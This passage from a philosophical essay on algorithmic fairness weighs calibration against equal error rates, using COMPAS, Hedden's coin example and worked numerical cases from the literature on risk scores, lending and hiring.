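For a given population, the total is the mean-squared error multiplied by a constant (0.186 in the example), so ranking scores by the total is the same as ranking them by mean-squared error. Two scores with the same error have the same total, however differently they treat the two groups. Minimising total "unfairness" therefore amounts to maximising accuracy.

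This ranking also depends on a value judgement. Of the three rules, the calibrated one has the smallest total but the widest gaps in error rates, at 14 and 30 points, while the other two have no gaps. Choosing the calibrated rule for its smaller total assumes that a unit of imbalance is no worse than a unit of miscalibration. Anyone who thinks imbalance is more than about 1.23 times as bad (0.0365 divided by 0.0298) would choose equalised odds. The calibrated rule makes 40 mistakes instead of 54, which is a good reason to prefer it, but defenders of equalised odds already know this and think equal error rates are worth the extra mistakes.

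More accuracy can widen some gaps between the groups. Suppose a new source of data predicts the outcome perfectly in A and adds nothing in B. Mistakes fall from 40 to 20, and the total halves to 0.0149. But among people with the outcome, the gap in average score grows from 0.18 to 0.50. Among people without it, the gap reverses direction and grows from 0.085 to 0.235. The total is small partly because these two gaps now offset each other. If a flag means a loan, every good borrower in A gets one, while half of those in B are still refused.

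The total halves, but whether lending has become fairer depends on which kind of complaint we consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one group fares next to another, from non-comparative ones, about whether people get what they are due. By the comparative standard, the new data gave good borrowers in B a stronger complaint, even though they are treated no worse than before. By the non-comparative standard, the data improved things for some people in A and harmed no one.

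Elzayn and Goldin claim only that less accurate rules increase other disparities by more than they reduce the targeted one "at least in weighted net terms", and they acknowledge that accuracy can conflict with a particular measure of fairness. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* emphasises that conflict and finds that equalised odds is in tension with a predictor's overall performance. The two results are compatible, because whether accuracy and fairness go together depends on which quantity someone has decided to call fairness.

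It also depends on the outcome against which accuracy is measured. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to an outcome variable that somebody chose, such as a job candidate's similarity to current employees, used as a proxy for being a good employee. Suppose, in the example, that 10 of the 50 people in A with a recorded re-arrest had committed no offence, 8 of them with a score of 0.8 and 2 with a score of 0.2, and that the other records are correct. Lowering A's two scores to 0.64 and 0.16 would match the real rate of offending. This change raises A's mean-squared error from 0.160 to 0.174 when measured against arrest records, but lowers it from 0.196 to 0.182 when measured against offences. An analyst with only the arrest records would conclude that the correction made the total worse.

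### What the arithmetic contributes

The arithmetic is still useful to ethics. If people can have a duty to do only what they can do, a proof that two demands conflict shows that nobody can have a duty to meet both. Where base rates differ, a regulation that required scores to be calibrated within groups and balanced in both outcome classes would prohibit every imperfect score, including human estimates. Erman, Furendal and Möller similarly argue in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that recognising the conflict stops developers from pursuing combinations of goals that cannot be achieved together.

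The conflict between calibration and balance depends on a condition that people might change. Political philosophers distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, from soft ones, such as institutions and economic conditions. It is a hard constraint that calibration and balance conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but the difference in base rates is a soft constraint. On this basis, Sahlgren (2024) argues in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* that collective efforts to remove the underlying inequalities could eventually make it possible to achieve calibration and balance together.

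Erman and colleagues agree that this is possible, especially for a model used in one restricted setting, but doubt that it helps much. Almost any ideal is attainable in a small enough setting, and a society might reasonably accept some difference in base rates in exchange for a model it can use more widely. Whether to accept that difference is again a judgment about values. A court also cannot change the base rates before it has to decide a case.

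The arithmetic can also expose interventions that move a disparity while appearing to remove it. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) describes classifiers that pass some cases to a human. If the remaining cases have equal base rates, the classifier can satisfy every criterion on them. With the 200 people, the software could decide all 100 cases in B, but only 12 high scorers and 48 low scorers in A. Both groups would then have one high scorer for every four low scorers, so calibration, both error rates and the share flagged would all match in expectation. The 40 people left for a judge would all be from group A, and 38 of them would be high scorers. A vendor could truthfully advertise software with no disparity on any of these measures, even though the disparity had only moved to the cases the judge decides.

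When a developer reports closing the gap in error rates without losing accuracy, an auditor who knows the identity can ask which other metric now differs between the groups.

This check works only for disparities in the recorded data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result seemed to reach parity on the traditional measures, but data from audit studies, which compare how employers respond to similar applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

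### Three ways to read the impossibility results

Many scholars take the impossibility results as proof of a moral dilemma. Hedden collects several statements of this view, including the claims that no program is unbiased and that race neutrality is unattainable. On this view, the company behind COMPAS and its critics each identified a real wrong, and no available score could have avoided both wrongs.

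Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, defend a more optimistic version. They draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine values can conflict and still all be valid. Each metric, they argue, encodes a moral stance that some people hold, so dropping a metric leaves those people unrepresented. They recommend that developers keep all the metrics and use tolerance bands to define how much inconsistency is acceptable.

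The existence of a fairness metric doesn't show that the ethical stance behind it is sound. Researchers have proposed more than twenty metrics, and it would be easy to invent another that conflicted with all of them. Tolerance bands, which limit how far a measure may differ between groups, only postpone the choice, because somebody still has to decide whether false positive rates may differ by two percentage points or ten. A tight band on one measure also forces a loose band on another.

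Hedden reads the results differently, suggesting that some of the criteria may never have been requirements of fairness. If fair prediction is possible, and no prediction can meet all the criteria, then at least one of them is not necessary for fairness. But the theorem does not show which one. It also does not show that fair prediction is possible, an assumption that anyone who accepts the dilemma rejects. Hedden therefore needs a separate argument about what fairness is, and he offers one that does not rely on the theorem.

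Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, think that both readings give the statistics too much weight. The theorem rules out perfectly balancing three group statistics, and they say that calling this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They accept labelling an equal true positive rate "equal opportunity", but think it is a mistake to believe that satisfying such a statistic makes a model fair. They also worry that the word "impossible" encourages resignation, as if every choice were equally legitimate because none is perfect. In their view, the theorems show that there are no easy answers but do not rule out right ones.

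Their criticism also raises questions that comparisons between groups leave out. COMPAS misclassified many people of both races, which would be a serious fault even if both groups had the same error rates. A score can also pass every parity test and still be used for an unjust purpose. Green (2021) develops this point in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, attributing the impossibility to the habit of judging a decision procedure in isolation from the society around it.

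Green and Hu are right about the inference from statistics to fairness, but some of these statistics count things that matter a great deal, such as people in jail who would not have been arrested again. In those cases, a conflict between two statistics is also a conflict between two groups of people, and giving the theorem a more modest name does not resolve it. The three readings are therefore less opposed than they look, since the same pair of criteria may express a real dilemma in detention but not in a setting where one of them has no moral importance.

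### Three uses of a metric

Much of the disagreement also comes from people using the same metric for different purposes. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher observes that auditors treat a metric as a necessary condition for fairness, so they take failing it as proof that a system is unfair. Developers who use the metric as a constraint in training treat it as a sufficient condition. They search for the model with the lowest error among those that satisfy the metric and regard the result as fair. Fleisher argues that neither use is sound in general and that a metric is better understood as evidence.

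He argues against treating a metric as necessary for fairness with the example of a city that must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the system gives every house the highest score. Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead in the two groups, and calibration fails. Yet every house gets treated, and nobody has a complaint. The system would fail the calibration test even if, as one could object, a score given to every house is no longer a prediction.

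A model can also satisfy a fairness metric and still be unfair. Fleisher imagines a college that admits white applicants using an accurate prediction of who will graduate, and picks the same proportion of black applicants at random. This satisfies demographic parity but is plainly unfair. *The Pokémon Theorem* generalises the problem by representing the difference between two groups' data as a vector, which each fairness criterion measures in one direction. Any finite checklist of criteria leaves other directions unmeasured, so a model can pass them all while the groups still differ.

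Training a model to satisfy a metric also risks what Fleisher calls news management, which means changing the evidence of a fault without changing the fault. In the 200-person example, a court could equalise the false positive rates by also detaining 15% of the low scorers in B. That would put 12 more people in jail, about 10 of whom would not have been re-arrested, and would not free anyone in A.

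To use a metric as evidence, an auditor first asks what a fair system would produce in the circumstances, then looks for departures from that. The arithmetic supplies part of this expectation. In the example, group A has 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, while B has 4 and 16. The same cut-off applied to both groups, and their different base rates produced this pattern, but an auditor might mistake it for a sign that the decision-maker minds wrongly flagging people in B more than wrongly flagging people in A. This is why the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, regards unequal ratios of the two errors as only suggestive of unfairness. Similarly, any score that is calibrated within these two groups and has this mean-squared error must have a net imbalance of 0.0298, so that imbalance is not evidence of a defect in the score. Miscalibration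 would be more informative, since nothing in the population makes it unavoidable.

An expected disparity can still be evidence of a fault elsewhere. Fleisher attributes the difference in re-arrest rates in the COMPAS data to unjust social conditions, such as unequal economic opportunity and biased policing, and he argues that a score that reproduces this difference compounds the injustice. He also holds that in pretrial detention the unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence of fairness that calibration provides, because the people harmed are those jailed unnecessarily. This judgment depends on a moral view about the burdens of detention. Someone could accept all of Fleisher's evidence and still side with the company if they think it matters more that a judge can read a score the same way for every defendant.

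## Testing the case for calibration

A judge who reads a score of 0.8 wants to know how likely the defendant is to be re-arrested. If the score is calibrated within groups, that likelihood is 80% for a defendant from either group. In the miscalibrated version of the 200-person example, 36 of the 50 high scorers in A have the outcome, as do all 20 in B. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 0.8 would then detain people from A on weaker evidence than people from B, probably without knowing it.

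In the usual argument for calibration, equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, as Hellman writes in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hedden adds the moral step in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*: if the same score is different evidence depending on a person's group, relying on it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

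This argument supports only the weaker form of calibration that Chouldechova uses. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome. The score then exaggerates risk equally for both groups. Hedden suggests that fairness may require only that the rates be equal across groups, and that whether they match the score is a matter of accuracy. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, mention the other view, that exaggerating everyone's risk is itself arguably unfair.

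### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's best-known argument is against the fairness metrics that compete with calibration. Everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm must predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

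Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then has 9 + 1 heads and room B has 6 + 4, so the base rate is 50% in both. Hedden checks eleven criteria from the literature, and these ten fail:

| Criterion (should be equal) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
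| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
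| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Calibration within groups is the only criterion met in this example. The others fail because the labels in room A are further from 0.5, which makes its coins easier to predict. Predictive parity is one of the criteria that fail (75% in room A against 60% in room B), so anyone who uses this example to defend COMPAS has to rely on the calibration of its scores, not on the equal reliability of its high-risk label.

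Calibration is easy to satisfy here because no label appears in both rooms. Each score matches its own frequency, but the rooms can't be compared at any score. Adding ten coins labelled 0.7 to each room would allow that comparison, but calibration would still hold and the same ten criteria would still fail.

Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, since a single fair prediction that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it. He thinks the algorithm is perfectly fair, so he also denies that a violation is a small unfairness that something else outweighs. His claim is only about whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to.

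He says that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. The coin example doesn't prove that it is necessary either, so he relies on the argument about evidence for that. He accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may be a sign that something else is wrong. He also accepts that an institution may have good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm if using it harms a disadvantaged group, though he would rather intervene elsewhere if possible. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour. If the charge burdens the poor, the city can keep it and cut their taxes.

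Each room supplies half of the heads and half of the tails, so the identity multiplies the mean-squared error by zero, and the total is zero. The gap in average score is +0.1675 among people whose coin lands heads and −0.1675 among the rest. With a weight of 0.125 each, the two gaps cancel. Elzayn and Goldin's "total unfairness" matches Hedden's verdict, but only by accident, because when base rates are equal the total is zero for every globally calibrated score, including one that gave everyone in room B a score of 0.5 and used the labels only in room A.

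### Predictions made from other people's records

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example covers only one kind of prediction. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a COMPAS score depends on what thousands of other defendants did, because a court cannot release the same person repeatedly to measure how often they are arrested. Even if the example shows that fairness does not require equal error rates when predictions are based on the individual, fairness might still require them when predictions are based on other people.

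Viganò and colleagues argue that the two kinds of prediction also differ morally. A car insurer might set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, or from the records of other people of the same age and sex. The second method seems to make the driver pay for what other people did, and several philosophers hold that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Other considerations can override this claim. For example, an emergency doctor should use group statistics if they improve the patient's chances. But since there is already a moral objection to predictions from other people's data, these predictions may need to meet a further condition to be fair overall, such as that their mistakes do proportionate harm in each group. Equalised odds might be that condition, though Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden has not ruled this out.

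The reply is weaker against Hedden's own extension of the example. In it, any calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending, including one trained on other people's records, scores people who are randomly assigned to two rooms. Depending on who is in which room, any of the ten criteria can fail, yet nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. So relying on other people's data does not by itself make equal error rates a requirement.

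A defender of equal error rates could require them only between groups such as races, which affect people's lives and records in ways that random rooms do not. Hedden accepts that difference, and his example cannot refute this narrower claim. But the claim needs an argument about race, and the objection to judging people by other people's data doesn't provide one. An insurer who judges all drivers by other drivers' records treats members of every group this way, and equalising the error rates would not make any of those judgments more individual.

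### What a score means for someone in many groups

Lily Hu's criticism goes to the positive case for calibration. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration for some of them does not fix what a score says about a particular person. In her example, eight equally large groups of people all have a score of 8 out of 10, meant as an 80% risk. The outcome frequencies are:

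| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, since every row averages 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we cannot tell from the frequencies which one to apply.

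Calibrating the score for more groups, including overlapping ones, reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need the assurance that calibration offers.

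A defender of calibration could claim only that the score means the same, on average, for women as for men. Hu replies that this does little for the individual whose score is wrong. She also questions Hedden's idea of unfairness "in virtue of" membership in a group. A judge who looks only at Emily's score is not treating her as a woman, as a white person or as a 20-year-old, and no statistic can show which of these explains the treatment.

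This refutes the claim that a judge can learn from calibration what a score means for an individual defendant. Calibration does guarantee something weaker: if a score is calibrated by race, someone who knows a person's score and then learns only their race has no reason to change their estimate of that person's risk. This matters to the people scored because, if a score is miscalibrated by race, using the same cut-off for everyone exposes one race to detention at a lower average risk than another, whatever the judge intends.

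Hu allows that calibration may have some other justification, and her criticism applies to the alternatives too. For example, we cannot infer the false positive rate for young black women from equal rates for black and white defendants. This is a reason to check more groups, especially combinations of race, sex and age, where there is enough data.

### Film recommendations, judges and hiring committees

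Fairness may require calibration only in some settings. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue for this with two cases in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* They count a practice as unfair if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group and leaves that group worse off.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that scores how likely they are to enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth -1, and staying away is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance is above 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule yields an average of 0.25 per film. Ann gets this average because the scores are calibrated for women. If men's scores are 0.2 too high, Bob also watches films he has a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average falls to 0.21. The service leaves men worse off than women because its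 scores are miscalibrated for men.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. Loi and Heitz imagine men and women receiving the same number of bad recommendations, where the true chances are about 10% for the men and 40% for the women. On average, a man then loses 0.8 from each bad recommendation, while a woman loses only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge labels prisoners high-risk or low-risk and keeps the high-risk ones in prison. The only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge starts from a calibrated score but uses different cut-offs for men and women to make their error rates equal. The label is then miscalibrated, but men and women who would not have reoffended face the same average harm, so nobody has suffered discrimination by Loi and Heitz's definition.

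That result depends on averaging the harm over people who would not reoffend. Under the equalised-odds rule for the 200 people, 13.5% of such people are flagged in each group, which is about 7 of the 100 members of A and 9 of the 100 members of B, so B is worse off when the harm is averaged over all members. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging this way would call for a different condition, which also does not require calibration.

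Hiring offers a more familiar case. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for jobs. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A committee that pays no attention to sex judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones correctly:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
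| Qualified and deemed qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified but deemed qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those deemed qualified who are | 84% | 27% |

"Qualified" is much better evidence about a man than about a woman. But an audit study of matching applications would find no bias, since changing an applicant's sex doesn't change the committee's decision. Most people also don't think the committee is unfair to men. If it tried to close the gap by giving every man five extra points, men could still complain of bias until the gap had closed completely, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds hard to believe.

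He presents this as a choice between three claims that cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it is unfair in sentencing, and the two settings do not differ in this respect. He considers several possible differences, such as the use of software, the involvement of the state and the fact that prison is a harm while a job is a benefit, but finds none convincing. If a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be odd for only one of them to be unfair. He therefore gives up the claim about sentencing, though he is less sure of this than that both settings should be judged by one standard. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, limits the argument to miscalibration caused by different base rates. Miscalibration with another cause, such as a stereotype, could still be unfair.

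The judge and the committee each give a yes-or-no verdict, so both cases violate predictive parity, which Hedden had already rejected as a requirement. This weakens both cases as objections to Hedden.

However, the hiring case also suggests an objection to calibration proper. Suppose the committee has to state the probability that each applicant is qualified, and knows only its verdict and the applicant's sex. To be calibrated within groups, it must state 84% for a man it deems qualified and 27% for a woman with the same verdict. Many people would call that sex discrimination. Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which the coins have no labels but everyone knows that they land heads 10% of the time in room A and 30% in room B. Calibration then requires using the room to predict. If he had to choose between calibration and blindness to the group, Hedden would keep calibration. That choice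 is easy to accept when the groups are rooms of coins, but much harder when one group is women whom past sexism kept from gaining experience.

More evidence would reduce the conflict. If the committee reassessed everyone it had deemed qualified, with the same accuracy and independently of the first round, about 98% of the men and 77% of the women who passed both rounds would be qualified. The gap would shrink from 56 percentage points to 21 without the committee using applicants' sex.

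### Matching averages to base rates

Benjamin Eva thinks calibration is the wrong requirement but shares the idea behind it, that scores should follow the facts about each group. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), he defends a criterion he calls base-rate tracking: the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates, neither exaggerating nor understating it. The calibrated score for the 200 people passes because the groups' average scores, 0.50 and 0.32, match their base rates. Giving everyone 0.41 fails because the average scores are then equal while the base rates differ by 18 percentage points.

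Calibration within groups guarantees base-rate tracking, but Stewart and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold. Raising every score in both groups by the same amount preserves the difference between the averages and ruins calibration. They also prove that the weaker criterion does not escape the conflict with balance. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and m the average amount by which the scores of members with the outcome fall short of 1. Then

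> average score − base rate = x − p(x + m)

Balance makes x and m the same in both groups, and base-rate tracking makes the left-hand side of the equation the same. So either p is also the same in both groups, or x + m is zero, which means prediction is perfect. Using ratios instead of differences gives the same result.

Base-rate tracking depends only on averages, so a bad score can easily satisfy it. Suppose someone assigned group B's twenty scores of 0.8 by lottery. B's average score would still be 0.32 and the criterion would still hold, but 80% of high scorers in A would have the outcome, compared with only 32% in B.

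Eva's own counterexample to calibration has a similar weakness. As Hu recounts it, an insurer scores drivers by credit record alone, giving 5% for good credit and 10% for bad. Among old drivers, the true accident rates are 2.5% for those with good credit and 5% for those with bad. Among young drivers, the rate is 3.75% whatever their credit. A score of 5% therefore favors the young relative to the old, a score of 10% favors the old, and Eva judges the algorithm fair because the two errors offset each other. Hu disagrees because the algorithm divides young drivers by a record that has no bearing on how they drive. Her objection is convincing, since a young driver with bad credit gains nothing when another young driver is scored leniently.

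Another objection is to the second half of the criterion, which requires the scores to reflect real differences between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and many people would think it less fair to search only the riskier passengers.

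The airport example is about how to treat people, so it does not show that a prediction should ignore the difference. Security staff could have accurate estimates for every passenger and still decide to scan every bag, so an accurate score leaves open whether to act on it. Scanning everyone is acceptable partly because it burdens each passenger so little. In Eva's example, a court predicts reoffending at similar rates for men and women even though women reoffend much less often, and ignoring that difference could mean months in jail.

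### A calibrated score that shuts a group out

Calibration does not measure how much information a score contains. Pleiss and colleagues showed with their method that a score can lose information about a group's members while staying calibrated within that group.

A lender could exploit this. Suppose the outcome in the 200-person example is repayment, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.7. Bank records separate the likely repayers in group A from the rest. Members of B have no bank records, but their rent payments show which of them are likely to repay. With both sources, the lender approves 50 people in A and 20 in B.

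Now the lender, wanting fewer customers from B, stops using the rent payments. Everyone without a bank record gets a score of 0.32, because 32% of them repay. Nobody in B reaches the cut-off, so the 16 people in B who would have received a loan and repaid it no longer get one, while nothing changes in A.

The new score is calibrated within groups. Borrowers in A who score 0.8 and 0.2 still repay at rates of 80% and 20%, and borrowers in B, who score 0.32, repay at a rate of 32%. The score also satisfies base-rate tracking and never uses group membership as an input. As in Hedden's rooms, no score occurs in both groups, so the groups' repayment rates can't be compared directly at the same score.

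The false negative rates do reveal a problem, since the lender refuses 20% of the good borrowers in A and all of those in B. But an honest lender without access to rent payments would produce the same figures. To tell the two lenders apart, an auditor has to find out which records each could have used and why it left them out.

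## Testing the case for equal error rates

The lender that stopped using rent payments kept its scores calibrated but refused every good borrower in group B. Complaints from such borrowers are the main reason to compare error rates.

We cannot distinguish this lender from an honest one that never had the records by error rates alone, but we can with an account by Lazar and Stone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. If B is disadvantaged, the lender that dropped the rent payments fails this test, because its mistakes in B rose from 20 to 32 and it could undo the change without worsening its predictions for A. The honest lender passes, at least until it can get the records. Lazar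 and Stone think unequal performance matters because of a group's history of injustice, which Hedden's rooms of coins do not have.

This test concerns accuracy, and the original score makes 20 mistakes in each group. Hellman thinks the direction of the mistakes matters more. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, she imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. If its mistakes mostly give good grades to unprepared men, well-prepared men can no longer stand out, and neither can well-prepared women if whoever reads the grades doesn't know the students' sex. Both can complain that the exam is poor, but Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available test.

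### People who cannot show that they are low-risk

Grant's argument for equal error rates starts from the evidence people can offer about themselves. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both re-arrest and default, so poor people who would stay out of trouble or repay a loan have difficulty showing it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In the 200-person example, 50 people in A are not re-arrested, and 10 of them have the high-risk score, compared with 4 of 68 in B.

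The complaint assumes that those ten people really were low-risk, which the table cannot show. Perhaps all 50 high scorers in A had an 80% chance of re-arrest, and ten of them happened to avoid it. Or perhaps 40 were certain to be re-arrested, while the other ten posed no risk but had similar records. The data would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would anyone's score have been wrong.

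A revised version of equalised odds compares people by whether they merited detention when the court decided, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose a risk above 50% merits detention. If every score was the person's true chance of re-arrest, the court made no errors in either group and the revised criterion holds. If everyone's outcome was already settled when the court decided, the false positive rates are 20% and 5.9%, as before, and the criterion fails. This version of equalised odds is a requirement of procedural fairness, because it says that people who equally merit release should face the same risk of being detained.

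The revision also avoids Hedden's counterexample, because the labels on his coins give each person's true chance and the algorithm misjudges nobody. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) cite Grant as a recent defender of equalised odds. They also doubt that the coins are a fair test, since real courts never know a defendant's objective chance of reoffending. The same lack of knowledge makes the revised criterion hard to apply, because an auditor cannot calculate its error rates from recorded outcomes.

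### Equal care

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes the groups receive. The cut-off reflects this concern, because choosing it means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose correct decisions do no harm and a wrongful detention is r times as bad as a wrongful release. Detention is then worthwhile when the risk is above r/(1 + r). The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 91% if a wrongful detention is ten times as bad.

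Hellman also connects fairness to how bad different errors are. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman points out that a legal standard can be stated either as a required level of confidence or as a ratio between the two errors. Requiring less confidence to convict black defendants would clearly be discrimination, and she argues that applying a different error ratio to them would be too.

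According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King treat a gap between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. But, as Hellman recognises, the ratio can differ even when the same standard applies to every group.

### People far from the cut-off

Blackstone's ratio is about people against whom there is a given amount of evidence, but an error rate also counts people whose cases were never close. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk above 50%, and two new groups, C and D, have these calibrated scores:

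| Score | People in C | People in D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50 |
| **False positive rate** | 29% (12 of 42) | 14% (9 of 66) |
| **False negative rate** | 17% (10 of 58) | 38% (13 of 34) |

The groups have the same number of borderline people, and the court treats them identically. The error rates differ only because C has more people with very high scores and D has more with very low ones. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

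As a result, a group's false positive rate can improve while its members are treated worse. In the 200-person example, suppose the police arrest another 120 people from A who pose no risk, and the court releases them all. A's false positive rate falls from 20% (10 of 50) to 5.9% (10 of 170), the same as B's. The ten people the court wrongly detained are still in jail, and 120 others have been arrested needlessly.

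Equalising error rates can also imply unequal concern. In A, the equalised-odds rule for the 200 people flags only some of the high scorers, chosen at random. This makes sense only if the court is indifferent between detaining and releasing someone with an 80% risk, and so considers a wrongful detention four times as bad as a wrongful release. In B, the rule flags some of the low scorers at random, which implies indifference at a 20% risk and makes a wrongful detention only a quarter as bad as a wrongful release. Relative to wrongful releases, the court acts as if wrongful detentions matter 16 times as much in A as in B. If fairness means equal concern, as Babic and Johnson King argue, this counts against the rule.

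Hellman still considers an unequal error ratio a reason to investigate, because it can point to biased data or to an earlier injustice that the score would compound. For example, Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with figures on drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. If he was right, a score trained on those arrests would be unfair to men even if it predicted future arrests perfectly, and an auditor would have to study the policing to detect the bias.

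### Filbert's grade

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his view, a fair procedure gives proper weight to the risk and harm of error for each person. It therefore uses the same cut-off for everyone unless errors harm some groups more than others.

He illustrates this with a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 and 20. In both sections, 80% of the Bs that the teacher gives are correct:

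| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if being in a different group would not have improved Filbert's position, he has no complaint about how the procedure treats his group.

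The point is stronger if the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, three of them undeserved. The false positive rate there is then 15%, still well below section 2's 40%, but a B is wrong 25% of the time in section 1 and 20% of the time in section 2. Filbert should therefore prefer his own section, despite its higher false positive rate.

However, the example leaves out how people's circumstances can affect the evidence about them. Unless the difference is due to chance, the same grading misjudges A papers more often in section 2 because they look more like B papers. Filbert's own paper would look the same in either section, so he still has nothing to gain by moving. But a black defendant may have reason to wish for the record that a white defendant with the same conduct would have. Race can affect where people live and how often the police stop them, the kinds of evidence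 that worry Grant. Long agrees that biased policing can make a score overstate some people's risk of reoffending, but he treats this as miscalibration against actual offending and wants to correct it directly. His argument shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove that such a problem exists, but people misjudged because of their circumstances may still have a complaint.

Long thinks that equal false positive rates seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are all short enough for a caving trip, but there are places for only 120. Everyone should have the same 20% chance of being left out. A court, however, does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble. Long still accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If many people in a community are needlessly in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage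 there, which is a reason to set a higher cut-off for that community.

### Levelling down

Another objection is that equality may come mainly from making people worse off. Suppose that a flag means a loan and the lender adopts the equalised-odds rule:

| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers who get loans | 40 of 50 (80%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 17.3 of 32 (54%) |
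| Loans to people who default | 10 | 6.8 | 4 | 9.2 |

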